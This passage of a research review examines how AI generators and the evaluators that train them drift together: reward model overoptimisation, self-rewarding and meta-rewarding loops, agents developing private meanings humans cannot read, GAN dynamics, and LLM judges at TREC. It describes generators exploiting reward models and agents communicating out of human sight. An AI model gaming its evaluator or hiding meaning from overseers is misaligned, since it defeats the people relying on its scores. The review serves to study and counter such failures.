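The two results differ because Feng and colleagues assume that a correct majority can outvote the mistakes, whereas in the regression every accepted value reflects the same misplaced centre.

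Feng and colleagues also show why an outside verifier is useful. They trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a problem with a single right answer. At least one of 50 candidate answers was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. Yet a stronger model is not always a better verifier. For news summaries written by Llama 2, selecting with the newer Llama 3 led to worse results than selecting with Llama 2 itself.

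### When the evaluator moves too

An evaluator that trains on the generator's output has no fixed centre. The following illustration is this reference's own and not a published result. It places the generator's output and the evaluator's preference on one line, which could stand for how much padding an answer contains. Let g be the generator's position, e the position the evaluator scores highest, and h the human standard. Each round changes the first two as follows:

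new g = g + a(e − g)

new e = e + b(g − e) + c(h − e) + d

The generator moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the output the evaluator rates highest. The evaluator moves a fraction *b* of the way towards the generator's output, which it trains on. The anchor *c* pulls the evaluator back towards the human standard, and *d* is a constant bias that each round of training adds again, such as a slight preference for padding.

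In this example, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and h = 0, and the starting values are g = 4 and e = 1. The table lists g first and e second.

| Round | No anchor, no bias | d = 0.05, no anchor | d = 0.05, anchor c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00, 1.00 | 4.00, 1.00 | 4.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.50, 1.75 | 2.50, 1.80 | 2.50, 1.70 |
| 3 | 2.03, 1.98 | 2.09, 2.11 | 1.94, 1.73 |
| 10 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.29, 2.36 | 1.40, 1.28 |
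| 30 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.96, 3.02 | 0.74, 0.71 |
| In the long run | 2, 2 | no limit | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the first case the generator and evaluator settle at 2. Their disagreement falls from 3 to 0 and the generator's error halves, but the evaluator's error doubles from 1 to 2. The meeting point is (ae + bg)/(a + b), where e and g are the starting positions, and the human standard does not affect it. Someone watching only the disagreement would conclude after three rounds that training had worked.

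A small constant bias makes the outcome much worse. With a bias of d = 0.05 and no anchor, the generator and evaluator both keep moving away from the human standard indefinitely, by about 0.033 per round. Once their initial gap has closed, they never differ by more than about 0.07, so the drift can't be detected from their agreement. With an anchor of c = 0.1, the error settles at d/c, or 0.5. Doubling the anchor would halve that error, but no finite anchor removes it. The anchor also works slowly here and takes about ten rounds to halve the remaining distance.

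The illustration ignores that real answers vary in many ways at once and that the rates would change during training. It also leaves out chance variation and loss of variety, and it keeps the human standard fixed although people's taste can change. It treats the generator and evaluator as separate, whereas Batjargal and Tomuro found that learning to assess and repair code can change how a model writes it. Most importantly, the evaluator can't learn anything useful from the generator's output, because the equations only let that output pull the evaluator along with it.

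#### Other assumptions about the evaluator

If both sides have outside information, they may not end up agreeing. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), a study of models that train on each other's output, includes an example with two models. Real data pull one model towards 1 and the other towards −1, while each model also pulls the other towards itself. When the pulls are equally strong, the models settle at 1/3 and −1/3. This point is stable, but it fits neither model's data. An observer can tell from the remaining disagreement that the two sources of data conflict.

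A more hopeful model lets the evaluator improve. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, compare a language model's ordinary answers with the best answers it can select from several attempts. They measure each by its uncertainty, the negative log probability that the model assigns to it, and write U_s for the ordinary answers and U_v for the selected ones. Both fall at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

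dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE

where E grows with the gap, and α is larger than β, so the ordinary answers catch up. If E is simply proportional to the gap, both end at (αU_v − βU_s)/(α − β), using the starting values.

Suppose U_s starts at 10 and U_v at 8. If the evaluator did not improve, β would be 0 and both would end at 8. If it improves half as fast as the generator, both end at 6, beyond where the evaluator began. If β were negative and the evaluator moved back towards the generator at half the generator's speed, they would meet at about 8.7, by the same arithmetic as in the unanchored illustration. Whether a moving evaluator helps therefore depends on which way the generator's output moves it, and that direction is an assumption in these models.

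Sun and colleagues fitted their curves to several language models and found that the selected answers stayed ahead throughout training. That supports their assumption about direction, but only as far as uncertainty measures quality. Uncertainty also falls when a model becomes certain of wrong answers, as happens when models are rewarded for confidence.

Sun and colleagues also found that a limited amount of outside data helped about equally no matter when they added it. The same is true in the unanchored illustration, where a single correction that moves the evaluator 0.3 closer to the human standard brings the eventual meeting point 0.2 closer, whether the correction comes in round 1 or round 20.

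### Agents that stopped using human language

Before language models began to grade their own output, researchers trained pairs of agents that had to communicate to complete a task. They saw the agents agree with each other while diverging from people.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used two agents, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. Both were first trained on human translations, then trained together on French sentences and their correct German translations. The first agent earned more reward when its English made the correct German more probable for the second, and the second learned from the English it received. In effect, the second agent was an evaluator that adapted to the generator's writing.

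On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation, the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of the gain in German did not require the drop in English. When the researchers froze the first agent and trained only the second, the German still reached 22.37.

Lee and colleagues then added two constraints. One rewarded messages to which a separate language model of English assigned high probability. Because this alone can encourage fluent sentences with the wrong meaning, the other rewarded messages that matched a picture of the scene. With both constraints, and the language model trained on the largest collection of text, the English score recovered to 24.75 and the German score rose to 28.08. Keeping the agents close to human language therefore also improved the task score. The picture constraint alone did little for the English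 score, which reached only 14.20.

But fluent and accurate language isn't enough to prevent the problem. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could pick it out. When the speaker and listener invented their messages from scratch, the listener chose correctly 98% of the time on difficult pairs of pictures, but people who read the same messages did no better than chance.

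The researchers then restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was good English and true. They varied how much of the system learned from the shared reward:

| What learned from the shared reward | Trained listener correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| That and the speaker's vision | 92% | 90% |
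| That and both agents' vision | 96% | 88% |

In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. The sentence had apparently acquired an extra meaning between speaker and listener, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. Human accuracy fell only slightly, and the listener's errors fell by two thirds over the same range. Still, every message would have passed a check of grammar and truth, and only a test with people could reveal the private meaning.

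Lazaridou and colleagues found a partial substitute for that test. A listener they trained on human captions and then froze predicted how well people would do, unlike the listener that learned alongside the speaker. Similarly, a judge trained alongside a generator may poorly predict how others will receive the generator's answers, even when those answers read well.

#### An anchor can fail late

In the two-variable illustration, even a weak anchor eventually stops the drift, but human translations were a less dependable anchor in the translation game. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) returned to that game in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* and mixed human translations into the training throughout. The English stayed good for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed. Giving the human data more weight lowered the German score and delayed the collapse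 but did not prevent it.

At the moment of collapse, training on the task and training on the human data began to push the agent in opposing directions. Lu and colleagues suspect a mismatch in subject matter, since the human translations came from recorded talks while the task used picture captions. They avoided the collapse by training the agent on both the task and human data, and repeatedly training a fresh copy to imitate it. This suggests that human data from another kind of task may conflict with the loop instead of correcting it.

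These agents were small by today's standards, and they could succeed at their task without producing readable English. Current language models start with a far stronger command of language. The closest parallel is probably a pair of models that develops conventions about tone or structure that the judge rewards but other readers don't understand or want.

### Adversarial networks and the evaluator's speed

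A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also trains a generator and an evaluator together, but it gives the evaluator outside information at every step. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method for producing images and other data. The generator turns random numbers into samples. The evaluator, called a *discriminator*, estimates the probability that a sample is real, and it trains on batches of both real and generated examples. The generator then trains to raise the probability that the discriminator assigns to its samples.

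For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data is the frequency of x in the real data and p_g its frequency in the generator's output. A picture that the generator produces three times as often as it occurs in reality scores 0.25, so the generator has a reason to produce fewer of them. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the only optimum is a generator that reproduces the real distribution exactly, at which point the discriminator outputs one half for everything.

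The discriminator is trained against the generator, whereas a judge that learns from its own verdicts may just confirm them. More importantly, the labels "real" and "generated" are always correct, because each sample's source is known. A GAN's labels therefore have no constant term like d, and a generator that matches the data is a resting point. But the discriminator measures only resemblance to the data, not which real examples are good, so the same method applied to essays would teach a model to write like the people in the collection, whatever their skill.

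Having the right resting point does not guarantee reaching it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce the problem to two numbers. All real data lie at 0, the generator produces the single value θ, and the discriminator scores a value x as ψx. With very small training steps,

θ² + ψ² = constant

so the pair moves in a circle around the correct solution, θ = ψ = 0. A generator that starts at 1 reaches the true value just when the discriminator's slope is steepest. The slope pushes it on to −1, and then the cycle repeats. With ordinary step sizes and simultaneous updates, the pair spirals outwards.

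Penalising the discriminator for a steep slope fixes this, at least when training starts near the solution. Mescheder and colleagues proved that this works for several penalties and used them to train networks on high-resolution images. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) extends the result to a newer objective, under which training also circles without a penalty and converges locally with one. Continued movement is therefore a poor sign of drift, because an anchored pair can keep circling the right answer and an unanchored pair can settle quickly and permanently on a wrong one.

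The two kinds of loop also differ in how fast the evaluator should learn. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that if the generator trains too much between discriminator updates, it may keep producing the same few outputs. A discriminator that falls behind is no longer trained on the generator's current faults, and each update also trains it on fresh real examples. In the unanchored illustration, the evaluator gains nothing from its updates, so slowing them helps. Cutting b from 0.25 to 0.025 moves the meeting point from 2 to about 1.14, and setting b to 0 leaves the evaluator at 1, where it began.

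*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026), by an individual researcher, checks this in a toy simulation. The generator produced sequences of four symbols. Only 4,096 such sequences are possible, so the true quality of every one was known exactly. The judge started with a partly correct measure of quality.

| How the judge learned | Final true quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
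|---|---|---|
| Updated along with the generator | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| One update per ten generator updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Also corrected with true quality scores | 2.21 | 0.99 |

With frequent updates, the judge's own scores kept rising after true quality had levelled off, as in the illustration. Slow updates did better than either frequent updates or none. The illustration can't explain why they did better than none, because its evaluator has no way to learn anything useful from the generator's output. One of the five runs with frequent updates got stuck at a much lower quality, which explains some of the difference in the averages, and Sarr reports only the best of three slower schedules. The simulation contains no language, so it gives a reason to test update speed in real systems but not a suitable rate.

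## Is it better to freeze the evaluator or to let it learn?

A generator can learn to exploit a frozen evaluator's faults. It can also improve so much that the evaluator can no longer distinguish the generator's good answers from its best ones, and the scores then stop providing a useful training signal. An evaluator that keeps learning can avoid both problems, but it can also pick up the generator's faults and start rewarding them. The outcome depends mainly on where the evaluator's new labels come from.

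### How far a generator can train against a frozen evaluator

*Overoptimisation* means continuing to train a generator after higher scores from the reward model stop corresponding to better answers. Measuring it takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained a generator against one of the smaller models. They used the large model's score, the *gold reward*, as the measure of the answers' true quality.

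The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where α sets how quickly the reward rises and β how strongly exploitation cuts into it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, and it is back to zero at about 55.

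Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the generator could train against them for longer. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as early stopping and did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the same curve fits direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

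These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the gold reward was correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that this setup therefore leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. Wen and colleagues later measured such a gap in students who approved faulty programs.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much a generator can gain from a fixed number of comparisons. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

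σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the spread of true quality among answers, and p the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels can at best identify the finest of these, and the best of many draws from a bell curve lies only slightly further above the average when the number of draws grows. If p is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.26σ, while a million allow 4.45σ. A hundred times as many labels raise the limit by little more than a third.

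They checked the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The highest gold reward grew roughly with √(log M), as the theory predicts, and much more slowly than M or √M. They did not train a generator, so the experiment tests how well the reward models select answers, but not what happens when a generator learns to exploit them.

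The formula implies that a frozen evaluator supports only a limited amount of training, and that collecting more labels in advance raises this limit slowly. But the formula assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing anything about the answers' quality. If they instead collect new labels on the generator's latest answers, the labels cover the kinds of answers it now produces, which is the main argument for refreshing the evaluator.

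### Refreshing the evaluator with outside labels

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, retraining it k times raises the gold reward at distance d by β · d · log k. Each round in effect repeats the first, so the highest reachable reward is k times as large. In the example above, four rounds would raise the peak from 1.36 to 5.44.

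Results in practice were less favourable. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter generator. In each round, the generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels, then trained the generator against this smaller model.

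In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. The best results came from keeping the labels from all earlier rounds and restarting the generator from its original version each time. Gains flattened after three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and gold rewards remained after the fourth.

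Keeping all the labels gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so some of the improvement could come from quantity alone. But the versions that used only the newest labels, or a sample of constant size, also did much better than the first round, so fresh labels helped even when the amount of data didn't grow.

Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that each round continues from where the previous one stopped. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, this arrangement performed worst. After the generator had exploited the reward model in the first two rounds, its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Blending the generator's weights with those of earlier versions led to steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. A better evaluator may therefore fail to correct a generator that has already learned to exploit an earlier one. Self-rewarding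 loops usually continue from the latest model, so a single bad round could make later rounds much worse.

#### Judges also go out of date

An evaluator can become outdated even when no generator has trained against it. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on answers from older or weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. The weaker models solved about 25% of the competition-style mathematics problems per attempt, and the stronger ones about 45%. All the problems had known answers. Each test pair held one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by recognising the better model.

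The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Part of this drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Comparing judges on the same answers removes this effect, and judges trained on the stronger models' answers then did 0.3 to 7.6 points better than those trained on the weaker models' answers. The benefit was largest when training used preference pairs. The newer judges also did well on old answers, where they were between 3.3 points less accurate and 2.1 points more accurate than the older judges.

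Developers may be able to update an old judge instead of training a new one. For two of the three models that Singh and colleagues trained as judges, updating an old judge on newer answers worked about as well on those answers as training a new judge. Unfamiliar questions were often a bigger problem than unfamiliar generators. Judges scored up to 10.2 points lower on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen. In a loop that also generates its own tasks, the questions and the generator change at the same time.

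Both studies support updating the evaluator, but each used labels from outside the loop, one from a gold reward model and the other from an answer key. Neither shows what happens when the labels have to come from the loop itself.

### Labels made inside the loop

In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the model's grading improved only as a by-product of training it to write better answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the grading itself. Besides writing and grading answers, the model acts as a *meta-judge*, comparing two judgements of the same answer and picking the more accurate one. The researchers took the answers on which the model's scores varied most and had the meta-judge compare up to 11 judgements of each, showing it every pair in both orders. They then trained the model to prefer the best judgement to the worst.

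They started from Llama 3 8B and ran four rounds, training the judge only in the first two. For comparison, they ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same safeguard against long answers. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length.

| Round | Self-rewarding | With judge training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
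| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The final difference of almost four points suggests that training the judge helped, though the difference was only 0.6 points in round 3 and grew in a round that did not train the judge. The increase could be a delayed benefit of the earlier judge training, or partly chance, since the benchmark has only 805 prompts.

The meta-judge has the same weights and scoring instruction as the judge, so it can correct careless judgements more easily than errors the model makes consistently. It also favoured longer judgements, just as the judge favoured longer answers, so the researchers had to filter out pairs in which the preferred judgement was too long.

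*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares how the current model and its predecessor rank the same answers, and trains less confidently on the resulting pairs when the rankings disagree. This should reduce the effect of random errors. But if both models rank padded answers higher, their rankings agree and the method treats the label as reliable.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* restores the fading contrast between the chosen and rejected answers in a pair by taking the rejected answer from a past model and the chosen answer from a future one. But the method has no independent check on the judge's standard of quality.

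#### Learning what to look for

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) divides the evaluator into a part that learns and a part that stays frozen. Qwen3-8B writes both the answers and a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, for each question. A much smaller frozen judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, applies the rubric. Training alternates every 50 steps between improving the answers and improving the rubrics. A rubric earns more reward the further it leads the judge to score an answer labelled better above one labelled worse.

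The loop can make these labels in three ways, each of which uses only the model's own output:

- The current model's answer counts as better than one from an earlier stage of training.
- An answer to the actual question counts as better than an answer to a question that the model has guessed from the first answer.
- An answer that the model wrote with a rubric in view counts as better than one it wrote without.

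The first rule is reliable only if training is working. If the generator has begun to drift, its later answers are worse, and the rule trains the evaluator to prefer them. The third rule is partly circular, because an answer written to fit a rubric will tend to score well on that rubric even if the criteria are poor.

The rubrics became more specific during training. In one mathematics problem, the rubric put most of its weight on whether the answer gave the correct maximum area, 144, so the small judge only had to check for that number. This makes judging easier but moves the difficulty to writing the rubric. If the model works out the wrong area, the judge will grade answers against the wrong number, and the same model writes both the rubric and the answer.

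Training rubrics and answers together gave an average score of 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, while two versions that trained the rubrics first and then froze them scored 68.0% and 68.3%. The whole lead over the better frozen version came from two benchmarks, one of programming and one of open-ended answers. Other settings affected the score at least as much. Using all three kinds of label gave 67.8%, and replacing the frozen judge with a larger one from the same family gave 66.5%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the rubrics should keep changing while the generator trains.

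A stronger finding is that an evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to its usefulness in training. Skywork V2, a frozen reward model, ranked 86.4% of answers correctly on RewardBench 2, a standard test of evaluators, whereas the frozen judge with EvoLM's rubrics scored 46.0%. Yet training against Skywork produced the weakest generator in the comparison, with an average score of 59.7%. Li, Xin and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation.

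Some outside evidence also suggests that the rubrics improved. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by experts, the small judge agreed with those criteria on 58.4% of pairs when it used the trained rubrics and 52.5% when it used rubrics from GPT-4.1. Guessing would give about 50%, so agreement remains modest despite the improvement.

### J-Zero and labels that don't depend on the Judge

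*J-Zero* labels answers according to how the models produced them, so that the evaluator can learn without training on its own verdicts. Each round trains the loop's three roles in turn.

1. The *Challenger* writes tasks and earns more reward when the Solver's answers get low scores. It loses reward for repeating itself or breaking the required format.
2. The *Solver* answers the tasks and trains to raise the Judge's score. It practises on tasks where its answers receive widely varying scores, because those tell it most about what to improve.
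3. The *Judge*, a reward model, trains on pairs made from the latest answers of the other two, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

Half of the Judge's pairs compare the Solver's answer with the Challenger's attempt at the same task. The Solver's answer counts as better because the Solver has trained to answer tasks and the Challenger only to write them. These pairs teach the Judge to recognise answers below the Solver's current level. For the other half, the Challenger breaks the task into three to five smaller ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the Solver's single-attempt answer, and is meant to show the Judge what answers above the Solver's current level look like.

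The main experiments used Qwen3 base models with 4 or 8 billion parameters as Challenger and Solver. With the smaller model, average scores rose in each of ten rounds, both on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Two earlier methods that also start without training data, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked in the second round. The table shows the final scores for the 4-billion-parameter model, including versions with a smaller Judge.

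| Judge used in training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8B, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B, learns from Solver–Challenger pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| 8B, learns from decomposition pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| 8B, learns from both | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B, learns from both | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Final scores were 1.66 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.44 points lower on open-ended tasks when the 8B Judge was frozen than when it learned. Most of the improvement over the untrained model did not require the Judge to learn, but learning helped with both Judge sizes. Starting from a different model, Llama 3.2 3B, the method added only 1.89 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones, so the large gains may depend on the starting model.

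The frozen version kept pace with the full method for the first three rounds, then levelled off. The researchers attribute this to the Solver reaching the limit of what the frozen Judge could distinguish. The results for the smaller Judge fit this explanation less well. A smaller Judge should reach its limit sooner, but the frozen 3B Judge led to a better open-ended score than the frozen 8B one.

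#### Were the labels right?

The researchers tested the labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to choose between the two answers in each pair. They showed it every pair in both orders and left out ties. In the first round, the Solver's answer beat the Challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons. That share later fell to about 66%, probably because both struggled with the harder tasks.

The decomposed answer won only 21.1% of comparisons in round 1 and fewer than half in each of the first three rounds. Breaking up a task doesn't help if the Solver gets the parts wrong. From round 4 the decomposed answers won more than half, and later 70% to 80%. Since the Judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of its labels agreed with Claude in the first round, which is close to chance.

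The loop survived this poor start, perhaps because each round trained the Judge on only about 500 pairs. Unreliable labels may be another reason the frozen version kept up for three rounds, since the learning Judge pulled ahead just as its decomposition labels became mostly correct. Adding the decomposition pairs only from round 4 would test this explanation and might improve the method.

One danger is that the Judge learns to reward surface features of decomposed answers, such as broad coverage, instead of quality. Results from RM-Bench, the outside test of reward models, are evidence against this. The Judge's accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style, and fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%, on pairs where the better answer is more elaborate. If the Judge had simply learned to reward elaborate answers, its accuracy should have fallen on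 the first kind of pair and risen on the second.

#### What remains unproved

Language models rather than people judged both the labels and the open-ended benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B judged two of the open-ended tests, and the generators in the main experiments were also Qwen models. If Qwen3.6-27B prefers output from its own family, that would favour the frozen and learning versions alike, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But if the learning Judge pushed the Solver towards a style that language models like and people don't, the change would look like an improvement on these tests.

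The smaller difference, on checkable tasks, is better evidence of real improvement because known answers and explicit instructions largely determine those scores. But the researchers chose when to stop each run by looking at the same benchmarks they report, so even these scores are somewhat optimistic.

For open-ended work, the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer the Solver's later answers, or whether the Judge's verdicts on those answers moved closer to human judgement. RM-Bench can't show this either, because its answers don't come from the Solver. To find out, people would need to compare answers from the frozen and learning versions over several rounds, without knowing which was which. J-Zero shows that a learning evaluator need not lead to early collapse, but the evaluator could still drift slowly from human judgement.

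### Does new information have to come from outside?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, make the main argument against expecting much from closed loops. When one model writes the tasks, solves them and checks the solutions, all the training data come from the same weights, and rearranging that material adds no information in the ordinary statistical sense. They point to earlier systems that peaked after a few rounds, and to one that tended to write trivial problems such as f(x) = x.

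Their claim is not that such a loop can never improve. It is that each round must supply more *learnable information*, which means regular structure that a model of limited size and computing time can extract and reuse. To define it, they look for the model P, within those limits, that minimises

|P| + E[log(1/P(X))]

for training data X. The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second measures how unpredictable the data remain once the model has learned what it can. The learnable information is the value of |P| for the best model. A list of random digits contains plenty of uncertainty but nothing to learn, while a list of zeros contains almost nothing of either kind.

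A closed loop can create learnable information when a task is easier in one direction than in the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a model can write factoring problems with their answers even if it could not have solved the problems itself. J-Zero's decomposed answers work similarly. The Solver uses extra computation to produce a better answer, and the Judge learns from the comparison.

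J-Zero's gains are thus compatible with the argument and support part of it. Liu and colleagues also say that the evaluator must keep pace with the solver, because otherwise its feedback becomes too simple to teach anything. They add that rewarding self-consistency does not guarantee a better evaluator. On both points they agree with the J-Zero researchers more than their paper's title suggests.

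The disagreement is about how long a closed loop can continue. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed source eventually runs out, so the system must look for new material outside itself and increase its capacity. Ten rounds are too few to refute this, particularly as they amount to only 150 training steps for the Solver. The loop also relied on more data than the phrase "zero data" suggests, because its Judge started as a reward model already trained on preference data.

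Learnable information is not a sufficient test of progress either, because a pattern can be easy to learn and still be wrong. If a judge always rewards padding, the generator's output develops a regular pattern that both the generator and the judge can learn. The definition of learnable information does not distinguish that pattern from better reasoning.

Aouad and colleagues' bound is more relevant to drift, because it concerns comparisons that reflect true quality. In their model, labels unrelated to true quality would produce no gain on average, however many there were. But they also assume that the generator starts with no knowledge of quality, whereas a pretrained language model has learned a lot about it from human writing. A loop that starts with a pretrained model can therefore improve for some time by making better use of what the model has already learned, but this can't correct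 an error that the generator and evaluator share.

Freezing the evaluator seems better for a short run in which the generator is well below the evaluator's level. It takes fewer resources, and in J-Zero a frozen evaluator did almost as well as a learning one for the first three rounds. In longer runs the evaluator should learn, preferably from outside labels on the generator's latest answers. If the loop has to make its own labels, ranking answers by how the models produced them is safer than using the evaluator's own scores, but only if someone checks that the assumed order is correct. In J-Zero, checking a sample of the first round's decomposed answers would have revealed that most of those labels were wrong. Developers can also keep the old evaluator until a new one agrees better with human labels.

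## Can the judges a whole research field relies on drift in the same way?

In most of the loops described so far, one team trains the generator and controls the evaluator. But a judge's verdicts can also drift from human judgement without a shared training loop, when many separate teams build their systems around the same kind of judge that later ranks them. The best-documented case comes from information retrieval, the research field behind search engines. Many of its newer systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer that cites them.

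Researchers compare such systems at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises every year. Teams submit *runs*, each containing one system's results for a shared set of queries. NIST's assessors grade the results, and the organisers rank the runs by those grades. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a large campaign in the tens of thousands of dollars, so an automatic judge that produced the same ranking cheaply would be very useful.

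To test a judge, researchers compare its ranking with the assessors', usually by *Kendall's tau*:

τ = (pairs of runs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. A score of 0.89 means the rankings disagree on about 5.5% of pairs, and a score of 0.5 means they disagree on a quarter of them.

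### The case for replacing human assessors

The debate centres on UMBRELA, an open-source judge that reproduces a method Microsoft developed for Bing. It asks GPT-4o to grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a query. In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on TREC runs from 2019 to 2023 and found tau values between 0.87 and 0.94. Its agreement with people on individual passages was much weaker, at 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

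Both results can be true because a ranking averages over many passages, so the judge's mistakes affect the ranking mainly when they favor one kind of system over another.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, then tried UMBRELA at TREC 2024 on fresh queries, with 77 runs from 19 teams. On the 27 queries that assessors graded without help, tau was 0.89 using nDCG, a measure that ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards a system for placing the most relevant passages near the top. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, but the researchers concluded that its grades "can replace fully manual judgments" for ranking runs. Having people check the tool's grades brought no obvious benefit.

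Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, partly because weak systems are easy to tell apart and raise tau. Without the bottom 15 runs, tau fell to 0.84, and among the top 20 it was 0.51. Researchers who want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones need the top of the ranking to be accurate. Clarke and Dietz also note that a team led by Guglielmo Faggioli found a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and still advised against dropping human assessors.

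Neither side could say how well two groups of human assessors would have agreed on those top 20 runs, because NIST had no budget for a second set of grades. With only 27 queries, some of the disagreement about the top runs is probably due to chance. The reply's stronger argument is about systems that don't exist yet.

### The co-adaptation spiral

Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, calls the process she expects the *co-adaptation spiral*. It has four steps:

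1. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its rankings with people's on the systems available at the time, few of which contain such a judge.
2. Developers build the same kind of judge into new systems, for example to re-order search results or to filter training data.
3. As this spreads, the systems that need ranking come to differ from those on which researchers validated the judge.
4. The judge then rewards systems partly for having access to its own signal, so its ranking stops tracking the human one. Companies and researchers may adopt worse systems while the leaderboard still seems to show progress.

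Dietz does not object to using a judge as a component. The gains are often real, and human assessors confirm them. At TREC 2024, Clarke's team used a judge to re-order the results of the organisers' baseline system, which moved it from 9th to 4th place by human grades. The problem is then grading the system with the same signal. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-matching method. BM25 would get a perfect score whether or not it was a good search method.

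A real improvement and a wrong ranking can occur together. In a hypothetical ranking of three systems, the developers of system C add the judge to their system, and the other two systems stay the same.

| System | Human score before | Judge's score before | Human score after | Judge's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

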